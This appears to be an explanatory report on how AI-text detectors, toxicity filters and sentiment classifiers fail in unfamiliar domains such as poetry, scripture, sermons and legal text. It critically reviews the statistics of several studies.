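The kind of text is a poor predictor of how large the loss will be. TLDR and XSum both contain news, but one lost 20 points and the other fewer than four, and the two story collections differ almost as much. When El Attar and colleagues compared the human texts across domains, ROCStories, HellaSwag, TLDR and WritingPrompts stood out, mainly on features that reflect length. Three of those four had the largest losses.

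The two settings also differ in the amount of training data. The classifier for SciGen alone had about 25,500 training texts, while the one that excluded SciGen had more than 300,000. The extra data may explain why the score rose slightly, and it may have hidden part of the loss on other domains. Holding out one domain also leaves similar ones in the training data, such as TLDR news when XSum is held out.

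Most of the average loss seems to come from a misplaced threshold. Mean AUROC fell only from .986 to .964. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, accuracy at the best threshold would fall from about 94% to 90%. Macro F1, which is close to accuracy here because the test sets are nearly balanced, fell from .903 to .800. By this rough calculation, poorer separation between the classes accounts for about four of the ten points lost, and the threshold accounts for the rest.

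To find out which features the classifiers depended on, the researchers removed one group at a time and retrained. Lexical richness was the only group whose removal lowered macro F1 on all ten held-out domains, by between 2.0 points on SQuAD and 27.8 on XSum. It has just three features:

- the type–token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words;
- lexical density, the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs;
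- the number of words in the text that occur nowhere else in the training or test collection.

The value of the other feature groups depended on the domain. Removing surface features, such as the number of words and sentences, raised the score on WritingPrompts by 3.8 points but lowered it on TLDR by 2.6. In a further test with four new domains and two new models, the three lexical-richness features alone gave a macro F1 of .894, compared with .811 for all 284 features. The classifier had apparently fitted patterns in the other features that did not hold in the new domains.

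This is good evidence that varied vocabulary was a useful signal in these collections, but it may be less useful elsewhere. A text's count of unique words depends on which other texts are in the collection, so it has no fixed value. The type–token ratio is less consistent in the three corpora for which *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports averages. Machine texts have a higher ratio than human texts in one corpus (0.590 against 0.555), a lower ratio in another (0.608 against 0.626) and the same ratio in the third. Length may explain the first result, since the machine texts in that corpus are shorter and short texts repeat fewer words. The ratio also varies with genre, and none of the ten MAGE domains consists of contracts, scripture or poetry.

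Many of the generators are also old. Of the 30 models, 27 come from the original version of MAGE, including GPT-3.5-turbo, the first LLaMA models and a version of FLAN-T5 with only 77 million parameters. El Attar and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-4-Scout and GLM-5.2. For the test on four new domains, they used GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6-sol, and AUROC was .923 for GPT-4 and .843 for GPT-5.6-sol. The gap between domains was larger. With GPT-5.6-sol, macro F1 was .993 on CNN news but .443 on a collection called DialogSum.

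### What detectors respond to in a new domain

Explanation methods try to show which features produced a particular score. The most common in recent work on detectors is SHAP, which divides the difference between a text's score and the average score among the features. For a linear classifier with independent features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the reference data. In the three-feature example, take a human report without an offer of help. Nominalisations contribute +2.20 and the missing offer contributes −0.66. Added to the average score of 0.07, they give 1.61, which corresponds to the probability of 0.83 in the table. This correctly identifies nominalisations as the reason for the false positive. It doesn't reveal that they are a shortcut, because that depends on how reports and labels combine outside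 the training data.

Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers to detect machine-written text from 30 linguistic features. They trained one set on PAN CLEF, a corpus of essays, news and fiction, and another on COLING, which covers more kinds of text. They then used SHAP to find which features mattered most. In the PAN model, it was the diversity of parts of speech. In the COLING model, it was the number of paragraphs, which is partly a matter of formatting, and how far a compression program could shrink the text. They conclude that the models had learned the peculiarities of each corpus instead of general signs of machine authorship.

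The study's main evidence of failure is that, after training on PAN, XGBoost (a classifier made of many decision trees) had an F1 of 0.969 on PAN but only 0.672 on COLING. This gap exaggerates the effect of the shift, because COLING was difficult even for models trained on it. A support vector machine scored 0.766 on COLING after training on PAN and 0.768 after training on COLING.

Neither score is impressive. Of the 10,000 COLING texts in the error analysis, 6,280 were machine-generated, and at that ratio a program that labelled every text machine-generated would have an F1 of 0.77. The best COLING-trained model flagged 74% of the human texts as machine-generated.

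There is also a problem with part-of-speech diversity, the feature that dominated the PAN model. The paper defines it as the entropy of the tags in a text, and reports averages for human texts of 2.3 in PAN and 12.0 in COLING. Entropy in bits can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of tags, so a value of 12 would require at least 4,096 different tags, and English taggers normally have a few dozen. A PAN-trained model could therefore fail on COLING because the feature was measured inconsistently, even if the genre were the same.

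Morloher and colleagues used SHAP to investigate errors on Wikipedia. RoBERTa trained on artem9k flagged only one of 1,199 human news articles as machine-written, but it flagged 339 of 2,000 human introductions to Wikipedia articles, or 17%. The machine texts in the Wikipedia test came from a different generator, an older GPT-3 model, so recall on Wikipedia is hard to compare with recall on news. The false positive rate depends only on human texts, so its rise must come from differences between the two human collections.

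The researchers argue that formal, factual writing resembles machine text because it has low burstiness, meaning its sentences vary little in length and predictability. They call this the Wikipedia Paradox. However, they did not measure burstiness, and they examined only a few articles with SHAP. In one, "John", "original" and "an" each pushed the score slightly towards the machine class. "An" occurs in almost any English text, so this is weak evidence about the effect of formality.

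The explanation also conflicts with another of their findings. In a machine-written news story that the detector missed, specific names such as "Mesa County Courthouse" pushed the score towards the human class. Encyclopedia articles are full of specific names, yet the detector flagged many human-written ones as machine-written. The higher false positive rate on Wikipedia is well supported, but the explanation for it is still a hypothesis.

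In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested how reliable such explanations are. They compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to a detector's output on altered copies of a text, and with Anchor, which produces if-then rules. In one test, they joined random sentences from human and machine documents and checked whether the word an explanation ranked highest came from a document of the class the detector had chosen. In another, they deleted the highest-ranked words to see whether the detector's decisions changed.

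SHAP did best on the automated tests and helped people most in predicting a detector's decisions. Participants rated LIME as the most useful, but their predictions got worse after they saw its explanations, so a convincing explanation may not be accurate. SHAP was compared with only two other methods, on three detectors published between 2019 and 2023. Methods that delete words have a particular weakness here, because missing words make a text unusual and may make a detector more likely to classify it as human.

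A more direct test is to change one property of a text and leave everything else alone. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) altered only the formatting of machine-written scientific abstracts. After subtracting the effect of a comparable placebo edit, they found that this reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions in three collections.

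They also tested whether benchmarks that are easy to solve with superficial features produce detectors that transfer badly. Across ten collections, they found no such relationship (rank correlation −0.16). Ten collections are too few to rule one out, but the result is a reason not to predict how badly a detector will transfer from the presence of a shortcut alone.

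## How well do AI-text detectors work on poetry?

Zero-shot AI-text detectors range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing on poems, and both extremes occur within modern Chinese free verse. These detectors use an existing language model to measure how probable a text is. They need no labelled examples, so they can't learn shortcuts from them. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described such detectors as immune to the losses that trained classifiers suffer in new domains, but poems are a hard test of that claim.

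### How likelihood and curvature detectors work

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. Machine text tends to contain more of the probable tokens than human text does. The simplest detector averages the logarithm of these probabilities over the $L$ tokens of a text:

$$\ell(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

This log-likelihood is the negative of log-perplexity, and a high value suggests machine authorship. Log-rank replaces each probability with the token's rank among the model's candidates, where 1 is the most probable. LRR is a ratio of the two.

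All three have a weakness that *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls the capybara problem. If you ask a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the answer is predictable given the request. A detector doesn't have the request, so the odd combination of words gives the answer a high perplexity, which is typical of human writing. The paper's detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing log-perplexity by log cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under a second, similar model at the same points in the text. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, and GPT-4's capybara paragraph scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901.

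Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar correction by subtraction. It keeps the passage fixed, draws alternative tokens at each position, and calculates the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of the log-probabilities of these alternatives:

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Bao and colleagues call this the conditional probability curvature. In their tests on news, human passages scored around 0 and machine passages around 3.

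To compare the measures, suppose a line begins "Above the roof there hung a" and the model allows only three continuations (the probabilities are invented). For simplicity, the example uses one model for all the calculations.

| Next word | Probability | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars-style ratio | Curvature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| moon | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| star | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.69 | 1.34 | −0.54 |
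| kite | 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.10 | 2.56 | −2.50 |

"Moon" scores as the most machine-like choice on all four measures. If the model instead spread its probability over many words at this point, "kite" would still lower the log-likelihood, but it would barely affect the ratio or the curvature.

### What verse does to the scores

The detectors' formulas suggest how the conventions of verse should affect their scores. A strict rhyme or metre can leave only one or two suitable words at a given position. If the detector's language model has learned the pattern, it gives the required word a high probability whether a person or a machine wrote it, so log-likelihood and log-rank rate human verse as more machine-like. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT adjust for this predictability, but these positions give them little evidence because human and machine writers have the same few words to choose from.

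Inverted word order, as in "Much have I travell'd", is improbable under a language model, so it makes a line look human even if a machine wrote it. Correcting the scores for the model's uncertainty helps only if the model was already uncertain at that point in the line. If it assigned a high probability to normal word order, the inversion still makes the line look more human on every score.

Human and machine-written poems are hard to tell apart partly because they share imagery, such as the moon, the wind and falling leaves. Poems are also short, which makes any average taken over their words noisier. If a model has memorised a famous poem, it gives each word a high probability, which makes the poem look machine-written.

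These are predictions from the formulas. None of the studies below varied rhyme or metre while keeping everything else the same.

### ChangAn: classical Chinese forms

*Who Wrote This Line?* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduced ChangAn, the largest of these tests with human poems from many poets. It contains 30,664 poems in classical Chinese forms, which have fixed rules for line length, tone, rhyme and parallel structure. Of these, 10,276 are by 282 living poets, whose work a model is less likely to have memorised. Four language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2 and Doubao Seed-1.6) wrote the other 20,388, using the titles, styles and forms of 2,569 of the human poems. The models wrote poems directly in one setting, and criticised and revised their work in the other. Human and machine poems both average about 59 characters, so length does little to distinguish them.

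The table shows AUROC for all the machine-written poems together and for each method of writing them. Zh-v3 is an existing Chinese detector, while the researchers trained RoBERTa on ChangAn.

| Detector | All | Direct | Revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-likelihood | 0.839 | 0.933 | 0.747 |
| Log-rank | 0.859 | 0.947 | 0.771 |
| LRR | 0.711 | 0.778 | 0.645 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.497 | 0.515 | 0.479 |
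| Zh-v3 | 0.724 | 0.756 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChangAn | 0.950 | 0.977 | 0.924 |

Log-likelihood works fairly well on poems that a model wrote directly, despite the strict form. But an overall AUROC of 0.839 can still mean missing most machine poems. If the scores for human and machine poems were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of human poems would find only about 18% of the machine poems. For RoBERTa, the figure would be about half.

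Fast-DetectGPT is no better than guessing on poetry. Li and colleagues suggest that strict form leaves too few alternative characters for its comparison to work. It did much better than log-likelihood on prose, with a mean AUROC of 0.989 compared with 0.868 in Bao and colleagues' tests on news, Wikipedia passages and stories by five older models.

Fast-DetectGPT may do poorly on the poems because it subtracts useful information. A text's log-likelihood is the sum of its expected value under the model, $\tilde\mu$, and the difference from that value, and Fast-DetectGPT uses only the difference. If the total separates the classes but the difference doesn't, the useful information must be in the expected value. Machine poems may keep to phrases after which the next character is easy to predict, which would raise their expected value. In the prose tests, the expected value alone had an AUROC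 of 0.50, so subtracting it lost nothing. This explanation is tentative, partly because the two detectors used different Qwen models to score the poems.

#### Why accuracy misleads here

The main test set leaves out the human poems that the models received as guides, so about 73% of it is machine-written. LLM-Detector-Small-zh, a detector trained on general Chinese text, flagged 3.9% of the machine poems and correctly labeled 98.7% of the human ones. Its accuracy was 29%, but it would be 73% at the same two rates if the class sizes were reversed. The 3.9% figure is uncertain because a separate breakdown in the paper gives this detector a recall of 52% on direct poems and 50% on revised ones, which can't average to 3.9%.

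The researchers also asked the four language models to judge the poems. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, at 40%, but it flagged 32% of the machine poems and 39% of the human ones as machine-written. All four models flagged a larger share of human poems than of machine poems, so reversing their answers would have improved them slightly.

#### Why the random split flatters RoBERTa

The researchers split the collection at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The 282 human authors average 36 poems each, so most of those in the test set will also have poems in the training set. The overlap is worse for the machine poems, because each human poem used as a guide led to about eight machine poems with the same title. A machine poem in the test set almost certainly has others from the same guide in the training set, and some of those may be earlier or later drafts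 of it.

RoBERTa's score of 0.950 therefore measures how well it recognises more poems by authors and generators it saw in training, on titles it also saw. The zero-shot detectors had no such training. A fairer test would exclude whole authors, titles and generators from the training data. The result still shows that the classes differ in ways a classifier can learn.

### Modern Chinese free verse

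Modern Chinese poetry has no fixed metre or rhyme, so testing detectors on it helps show whether strict form is the main problem. *Benchmarking the Detection of LLMs-Generated Modern Chinese Poetry* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 800 poems by six professional poets and 41,600 poems by four language models. The models responded to 13 kinds of prompt, the simplest of which gave only the title of a human poem. The table shows the detectors' AUROC on these poems.

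| Detector | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-likelihood | 0.734 | 0.501 | 0.648 | 0.997 |
| Binoculars | 0.476 | 0.686 | 0.939 | 0.840 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.432 | 0.547 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

Fast-DetectGPT fails on poems from two of the generators in ChangAn but works on poems from the other two. It can therefore detect some AI-generated poems, and metre and rhyme can't fully explain its failures.

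GLM-4's poems are easy to detect partly because they are long, averaging 266 words against 172 for the human poems. When the prompt specified the human poem's number of stanzas and lines, the mean F1 across six detectors fell from 0.92 to 0.84. When GLM-4 was prompted to imitate a human poem's style with a new title and content, the mean F1 fell to 0.62.

The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.5. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the second word's probability rises to 0.28 at 1.5 and falls to 0.12 at 0.7. High temperatures therefore remove some of the predictability that zero-shot detectors rely on. Lowering GPT-4.1's temperature from 1.5 to 0.7 raised the F1 of log-likelihood from 0.65 to 0.96 and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.47 to 0.70. RoBERTa, which was trained on the poems,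 stayed at 0.81. Much of the apparent difficulty of detecting GPT-4.1's poems thus came from the high temperature.

### The same human poems with a harder prompt

*Seeing the Poem* (2026) reused the 800 human poems but required each machine poem to keep the title, theme, imagery and every noun of a human poem while changing its style. The temperature was again 1.5, but most of the zero-shot detectors did much worse. On GLM-4's poems, the F1 of log-likelihood fell from 0.985 in the earlier study to 0.45. The genre, the human poems and the detector were the same, but the new prompt had removed the difference in length between human and machine poems and much of the difference in vocabulary.

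Several results in the study are close to 0.33, which on a balanced test set means that nearly all the poems received the same label. Log-likelihood flagged almost every poem when the machine poems came from GPT-4.1, but detected none of DeepSeek-R1's poems. The study doesn't report AUROC, so these results could reflect a badly placed threshold, scores that no longer separate human from machine poems, or both.

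As a remedy, the paper proposes showing a multimodal language model a picture along with the poem. An image generator made each picture from the human-written version. The table gives mean macro F1 for Gemini 3 Flash under four prompts.

| Information in the prompt | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|
| The poem alone | 0.703 |
| Plus one labelled pair of human and machine poems | 0.795 |
| Plus pictures | 0.806 |
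| Plus an account of how the poems and pictures were made | 0.857 |

RoBERTa, trained on similar pairs, scored 0.845, so Gemini's final lead is too small to mean much. The pictures added only one point, while explaining how the dataset was made added five. The method would also be hard to use in practice, because an editor who receives a suspicious poem has no human original from which to make the picture.

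### English poems and the role of rhyme

English-language benchmarks have included poetry since at least 2024, when Dugan and colleagues made it one of the eight main domains in RAID, a large collection of machine-generated texts. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that machine poems are especially hard to detect, which it traces partly to RAID. The researchers collected 1,513 poems by 11 authors from social media, literary websites and personal archives. They then used three open models to imitate these authors, producing 4,457 usable poems.

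| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4, asked to judge | 93% | 20% |
| Log-likelihood | 91% | 26% |
| LRR | 84% | 33% |
| Binoculars | 52% | 23% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | 34% |

Gemma 4's accuracy was 90% on this collection, which is 75% machine-written, although it called one in five human poems machine-generated.

Gemma also gave a main reason for each judgement. For the roughly 300 human poems it misclassified, the most common reason was a rigid, predictable rhyme scheme (30%), followed by generic or clichéd metaphors (27%). It also cited rhyme for 37% of the machine poems it identified correctly. This fits the idea that regular rhyme makes human verse look generated. However, a language model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer, and nobody rewrote the poems without rhyme to see whether the label changed. The finding also doesn't show how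 rhyme affects log-likelihood.

For 47% of the human poems that Gemma correctly classified as human, the main reason was non-standard grammar, spelling or text-speak, such as "u" for "you". Many of these features are unlikely in edited writing, which may help explain why log-likelihood did so well. The result could be different for carefully edited human poems.

In the same study, sixteen human readers made 320 judgements, and only 45% were correct. The survey asked how strongly five features, such as clarity and originality, suggested that a machine had written each poem. It didn't ask directly who had written the poem, so the result is weak evidence of how well readers can recognize machine-written poetry.

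### Why do the rankings change between studies?

The table compares macro F1 across the four studies. The modern Chinese columns are averages over four generators, and the 2025 column uses the title-only prompt.

| Detector | Classical Chinese | Modern Chinese, 2025 | Modern Chinese, 2026 | English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-likelihood | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| LRR | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
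| Binoculars | – | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa, trained on poems | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | – |

In 2025, the four zero-shot detectors had almost the same overall scores because their successes and failures on different generators averaged out. A test with DeepSeek-R1 alone would have put Fast-DetectGPT far ahead of log-likelihood, and a test with GPT-4.1 alone would have put log-likelihood far ahead. The choice of generators can therefore determine the ranking, apart from any effect of genre.

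Accuracy also depends on the prompts, the human poems and the training data, so a single figure for "accuracy on poetry" would hide important differences. A prompt that keeps a poem's nouns removes differences in vocabulary that a title-only prompt allows. The human poems also vary, since some are by professional poets and others by people posting on social media. RoBERTa's high scores are more consistent, but in every case it had trained on poems from the same collection.

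### Is verse the problem, or are the texts just short?

Li and colleagues also tested groups of six and twelve poems, as if an editor had received a collection. This makes it possible to estimate the effect of brevity. If each poem's score is an independent measurement with the same spread, averaging $n$ poems leaves the gap between the classes unchanged but divides the noise by $\sqrt n$. For normally distributed scores,

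$$\text{AUROC}_n=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt n\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this prediction with the results.

| Detector | One poem | Six, predicted | Six, measured | Twelve, predicted | Twelve, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-likelihood | 0.839 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 |
| Log-rank | 0.859 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
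| LRR | 0.711 | 0.913 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.452 | 0.489 | 0.453 |

Log-likelihood and log-rank closely match the prediction. Their errors on single classical poems are about what we would expect from a weak but real signal in 59 characters. LRR improves faster than predicted as poems are pooled, perhaps because a ratio of two averages is unstable in a very short text. Pooling helps only if all the poems in a group have the same origin, so it can't make a judgement about one poem more reliable.

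Fast-DetectGPT did no better on ChangAn when given twelve poems than when given one, so brevity doesn't explain its failure there. Something about these poems, or about how the models generated them, removes the difference it measures. Length doesn't explain the results on free verse either. Log-likelihood could not separate the modern human poems from DeepSeek-V3's at all, even though the modern human poems are about three times as long as the classical ones.

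Any drop in accuracy that the poems' brevity doesn't explain could come from temperature and prompts rather than verse itself, since both had large effects within a single genre. To isolate the effect of verse, researchers would need to run the same detectors on prose of the same length, from the same generators at the same settings. None of the four studies includes that comparison.

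## Why do sermons and legal terms mislead classifiers?

Sermons and legal terms use conventional wording that is rare elsewhere or means something different there. Both are mostly prose, so metre and line breaks can't explain the errors classifiers make on them. One toxicity filter gave a passage of scripture almost the highest possible score, but hardly anyone has measured errors on modern sermons. There is more evidence on legal text, but it seems to conflict. AI-text detectors separate human from machine writing especially well in one legal collection, yet some of them flag the US Constitution as machine-written.

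### Toxicity scores on scripture

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted to filter harmful passages out of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text for training language models. Most of it comes from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. They first tried an existing filter, a version of RoBERTa trained on contemporary web text, and looked at the passages with the highest toxicity scores. Many of these were not toxic by the researchers' own standards.

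Some came from the Bible. The example given is from Deuteronomy 14 in the King James Version. It tells the Israelites not to eat animals that died naturally, not to cook a young goat in its mother's milk, and to eat their tithe of corn, wine and oil in a place God will choose. The filter gave it a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1.

Arnett and colleagues suggest that the archaic language may have caused the high score, because the filter's training data contained nothing like it. This is a reasonable guess, but particular words may also have raised the score. The researchers found the filter too sensitive to words such as "fear", and the passage ends with an instruction to fear the Lord. It also contains "dieth", "stranger" and "alien", and abusive comments about immigrants may use the last two. A French passage about church bell inscriptions, full of capital letters and scanning errors, scored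 0.97, so the filter may give high scores to many kinds of unfamiliar text, archaic or not.

Scoring a modern translation of the same verses would help decide between these explanations. If its score were low, the old wording would be responsible for the original's high score. If its score were also high, the cause would more likely be the subject matter or the words both versions share. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

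The example doesn't give a false positive rate either. Arnett and colleagues picked it from the texts with the highest scores, so harmless passages with low scores could not have been chosen. The King James Bible has about 31,000 verses, so a filter that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would still produce about 31 examples to choose from.

### The replacement classifier

Arnett and colleagues then built their own classifier, Celadon. It gives each text five scores from 0 to 3, one for violence and four for bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. A text that mentions violence without promoting it should score 0, and one that calls for violence should score 3. On this scale, a threat and a chronicle of a battle can get different scores even if both contain the word "slay".

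Nearly all the training labels came from a language model. The researchers used 15 short texts annotated by people to choose between three models and refine the prompt. The chosen model, Llama 3.1, then labelled two million passages in nine languages. Celadon, a much smaller network, learned to reproduce these labels by training on about 640,000 of the passages.

Celadon gave the same score as Llama on 80% to 98.5% of about 133,000 held-out passages, depending on the category. These figures overstate how well Celadon performs because most of the scores are 0. In the training data, 97.9% of the scores for ability were 0, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well in that category. The researchers therefore also report a weighted accuracy, which was between 0.70 and 0.75.

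The test measures agreement with Llama, not with people, and Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence. If Llama mislabeled a biblical battle as incitement and Celadon didn't, the test would count Celadon's answer as wrong. The evaluation has no separate result for scripture and no new score for the Deuteronomy passage, so it doesn't show whether Celadon solved that problem.

The rules for using Celadon's scores may do more to protect scripture than the classifier itself. A text with a total of 7 or more goes to Llama, which can rewrite it. A text with a total of 4 to 6, or with a single score of 3 and no other points, stays in the collection with a content warning. If Celadon scored a battle in the Book of Joshua at 3 for violence and 2 for religious bias, the total would be 5, so the text would stay with a warning. A filter that deleted everything above 0.5 on the old scale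 would have removed Deuteronomy's food laws.

### Sentiment in the Sermon on the Mount

Translations of the Bible express roughly the same content in different registers, so they are useful for testing the effect of wording. In *Large language model for Bible sentiment analysis*, Vora, Blau and colleagues (2024) compared five English translations of the Sermon on the Mount (Matthew 5–7). They applied a classifier to each of the 111 verses. It had been trained to recognise ten sentiments using 10,000 tweets that experts labelled during the COVID-19 pandemic.

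The most common label in the King James Version was "joking". Vora and colleagues acknowledge this is wrong for a religious text with a serious tone, and suggest the model mistook metaphors for jokes. They then partly defend the label, saying it indicates some humour.

Archaic wording can't be the whole explanation. The classifier labelled the command to turn the other cheek as joking in all five translations, including one with a restricted vocabulary of simple English words. It did the same with the verse about removing the beam from your own eye before the mote from your brother's.

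The way the researchers prepared the text may have contributed to the errors. They used the Natural Language Toolkit to remove stop words, which are common words assumed to carry little meaning. The toolkit's standard English list includes "not", so if they used it unchanged, the classifier received "resist not evil" as "resist evil".

Moving from tweets to scripture changes the topic, period and genre together, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It doesn't use human labels for the verses, so it can't compare the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on tweets.

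### Modern sermons

A modern sermon is a talk, and its text is often an automatic transcript. The Sermon on the Mount is scripture, despite its name. Scripture is much easier for researchers to obtain than modern sermons. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, found that thousands of papers on language processing seem to use religious texts, mainly the Bible and the Quran. In a sample of 88 papers that mentioned the Bible, machine translation was the most common application, at 23%.

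Pew Research Center's *Computational analysis of nearly 50,000 sermons reveals differences in length and content* is a much larger source on modern preaching. It covers 49,719 sermons from eight weeks in 2019 that 6,431 American churches had posted online. The most widespread words were "say", "people" and "come". Someone who heard every sermon that a single evangelical church posted over those weeks had about a 10% chance of hearing "eternal hell" or a close variant, and a 99% chance of hearing "love". If a toxicity filter overreacts to talk of damnation, it might still make few errors on typical sermons, and most of its errors might come from a small number of churches.

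Length is a more general problem. The median sermon in this collection had 5,502 words, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *In the Beginning Was the Word*. A BERT classifier that can process only about 330 words would cover 6% of it. Those words might not be from the sermon, since some churches posted hymns, prayers and Bible readings in the same recording.

#### Finding the sermons

Pew also had to build a classifier to find sermons on church websites, where they appear alongside budgets and potluck notices. Dennis Quinn, who led the project, told Pew Charitable Trusts that the program returned between 800,000 and a million supposed sermons every morning for weeks, most of them useless. Even if one morning's 900,000 results had included every sermon in the final collection, those sermons would have been less than 6% of the results.

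Precision tends to be low when the positive class is this rare, as in the earlier example of unfavourable reviews. Pew's researchers improved their results by refining the word choices, document lengths and formatting that the program looked for.

Studies of sermon topics face the same problem because many topics are rare. In *Political Speech in Religious Sermons* (2021), Boussalis, Coan and Holman trained their classifiers on labelled sermon text. For a later study, Pew Research Center (2021) developed a classifier to find which of 12,832 sermons and services from autumn 2020 discussed the election, the pandemic or racism. Labelling examples from the target genre makes sense for studying sermons, but it avoids the genre shift we would need to measure.

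None of these projects tested an existing toxicity filter, sentiment classifier or AI-text detector for errors on modern sermons. The result for Deuteronomy can't replace such a test, because most modern sermons don't sound like the King James Bible.

### Law in C-HAT-Bench

AI-text detectors have had a much better test on legal text. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 human texts in Chinese from each of five domains. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced more than 240,000 variants. Depending on the setting, the models continued a text from its opening, filled in missing parts, rewrote the whole text or wrote a new one from a prompt. The human texts average about 1,250 characters in every domain, so differences in their length can't explain why some domains are easier than others.

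The researchers tested ten zero-shot detectors and seven trained on labelled examples. They plotted each group's results separately in each of the four settings, and law had the highest median AUROC in all eight plots. The table gives AUROC averaged over the settings for some detectors. Its medians are calculated from these averages and include the detectors not shown.

| Detector | Law | Encyclopedia | Q&A | News | Literature |
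|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-likelihood | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.698 | 0.618 | 0.575 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.783 | 0.604 | 0.655 | 0.552 | 0.602 |
| Binoculars | 0.801 | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.662 | 0.809 |
| SpecDetect | 0.958 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.790 | 0.675 |
| **Median, 10 zero-shot** | 0.853 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.923 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.870 | 0.627 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.594 |
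| OpenAI RoBERTa | 0.508 | 0.390 | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.572 |
| **Median, 7 trained** | 0.663 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.594 |

Law is clearly the easiest domain for the zero-shot detectors. On legal text, SpecDetect, which measures how strongly the probabilities of successive tokens fluctuate, ranks a machine text above a human one 96% of the time. When the four settings are averaged, the trained detectors do no better on law than on news and Q&A, and law is the best domain for only three of the seven.

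Yang and colleagues suggest that the restricted vocabulary and structure of legal writing make machine-generated text easier to detect. Their law texts are criminal case documents, and the human versions keep their case numbers, dates and references to statutes. These details are hard for a language model to predict, so they may also make the human documents look more human. The study doesn't test this by removing the details, and its results may not apply to contracts or website terms, which contain fewer of them.

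In the same benchmark, law can also be a difficult test domain, depending on the training data. A detector trained only on Q&A was 61.8% accurate on law but averaged about 86% on the other three unseen domains. When trained only on news, it was between 86.1% and 88.6% accurate on every other domain, including law.

The result of 61.8% is especially poor because the researchers used the labels of the test texts to choose the best threshold for each test. They chose the one that maximised Youden's $J$, which is recall minus the false positive rate. If the two classes are the same size,

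$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1+J}{2}$$

so an accuracy of 61.8% means that $J$ was only about 0.24. No other threshold would have given a higher accuracy. The detector had lost most of its ability to separate human from machine texts, even though several detectors that use token probabilities found law easier than any other domain.

### Why do some detectors flag the US Constitution?

The US Constitution is a well-known false positive. In July 2023, Benj Edwards reported in *Ars Technica* that GPTZero, a commercial detector, had classified it as almost certainly machine-written. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, explained that the Constitution appears so often in language models' training data that they learn to generate similar text.

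Binoculars makes the same mistake, although it corrects for how predictable a passage is. Hans and colleagues tested it on 11 famous texts, and it classified three as machine-written because they scored below its threshold of 0.901. The Constitution had the most machine-like score, at 0.76. Hans and colleagues argue that a memorised text is a special case because a person wrote it, but a language model is also likely to produce it. Flagging such a text might be useful in a search for plagiarism, but it would be wrong to conclude that a machine wrote it.

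Many legal texts less famous than the Constitution are also widely copied. The MIT License appears in a huge number of software projects, and many contracts share almost identical clauses about which country's law applies. Detectors based on perplexity would probably flag these texts for the same reason they flag the Constitution. Even a new contract may be predictable, because drafters use fixed phrases and repeat defined terms. A model is less likely to have memorised the facts of an individual criminal case, so the Constitution and the documents in C-HAT-Bench are quite different tests.

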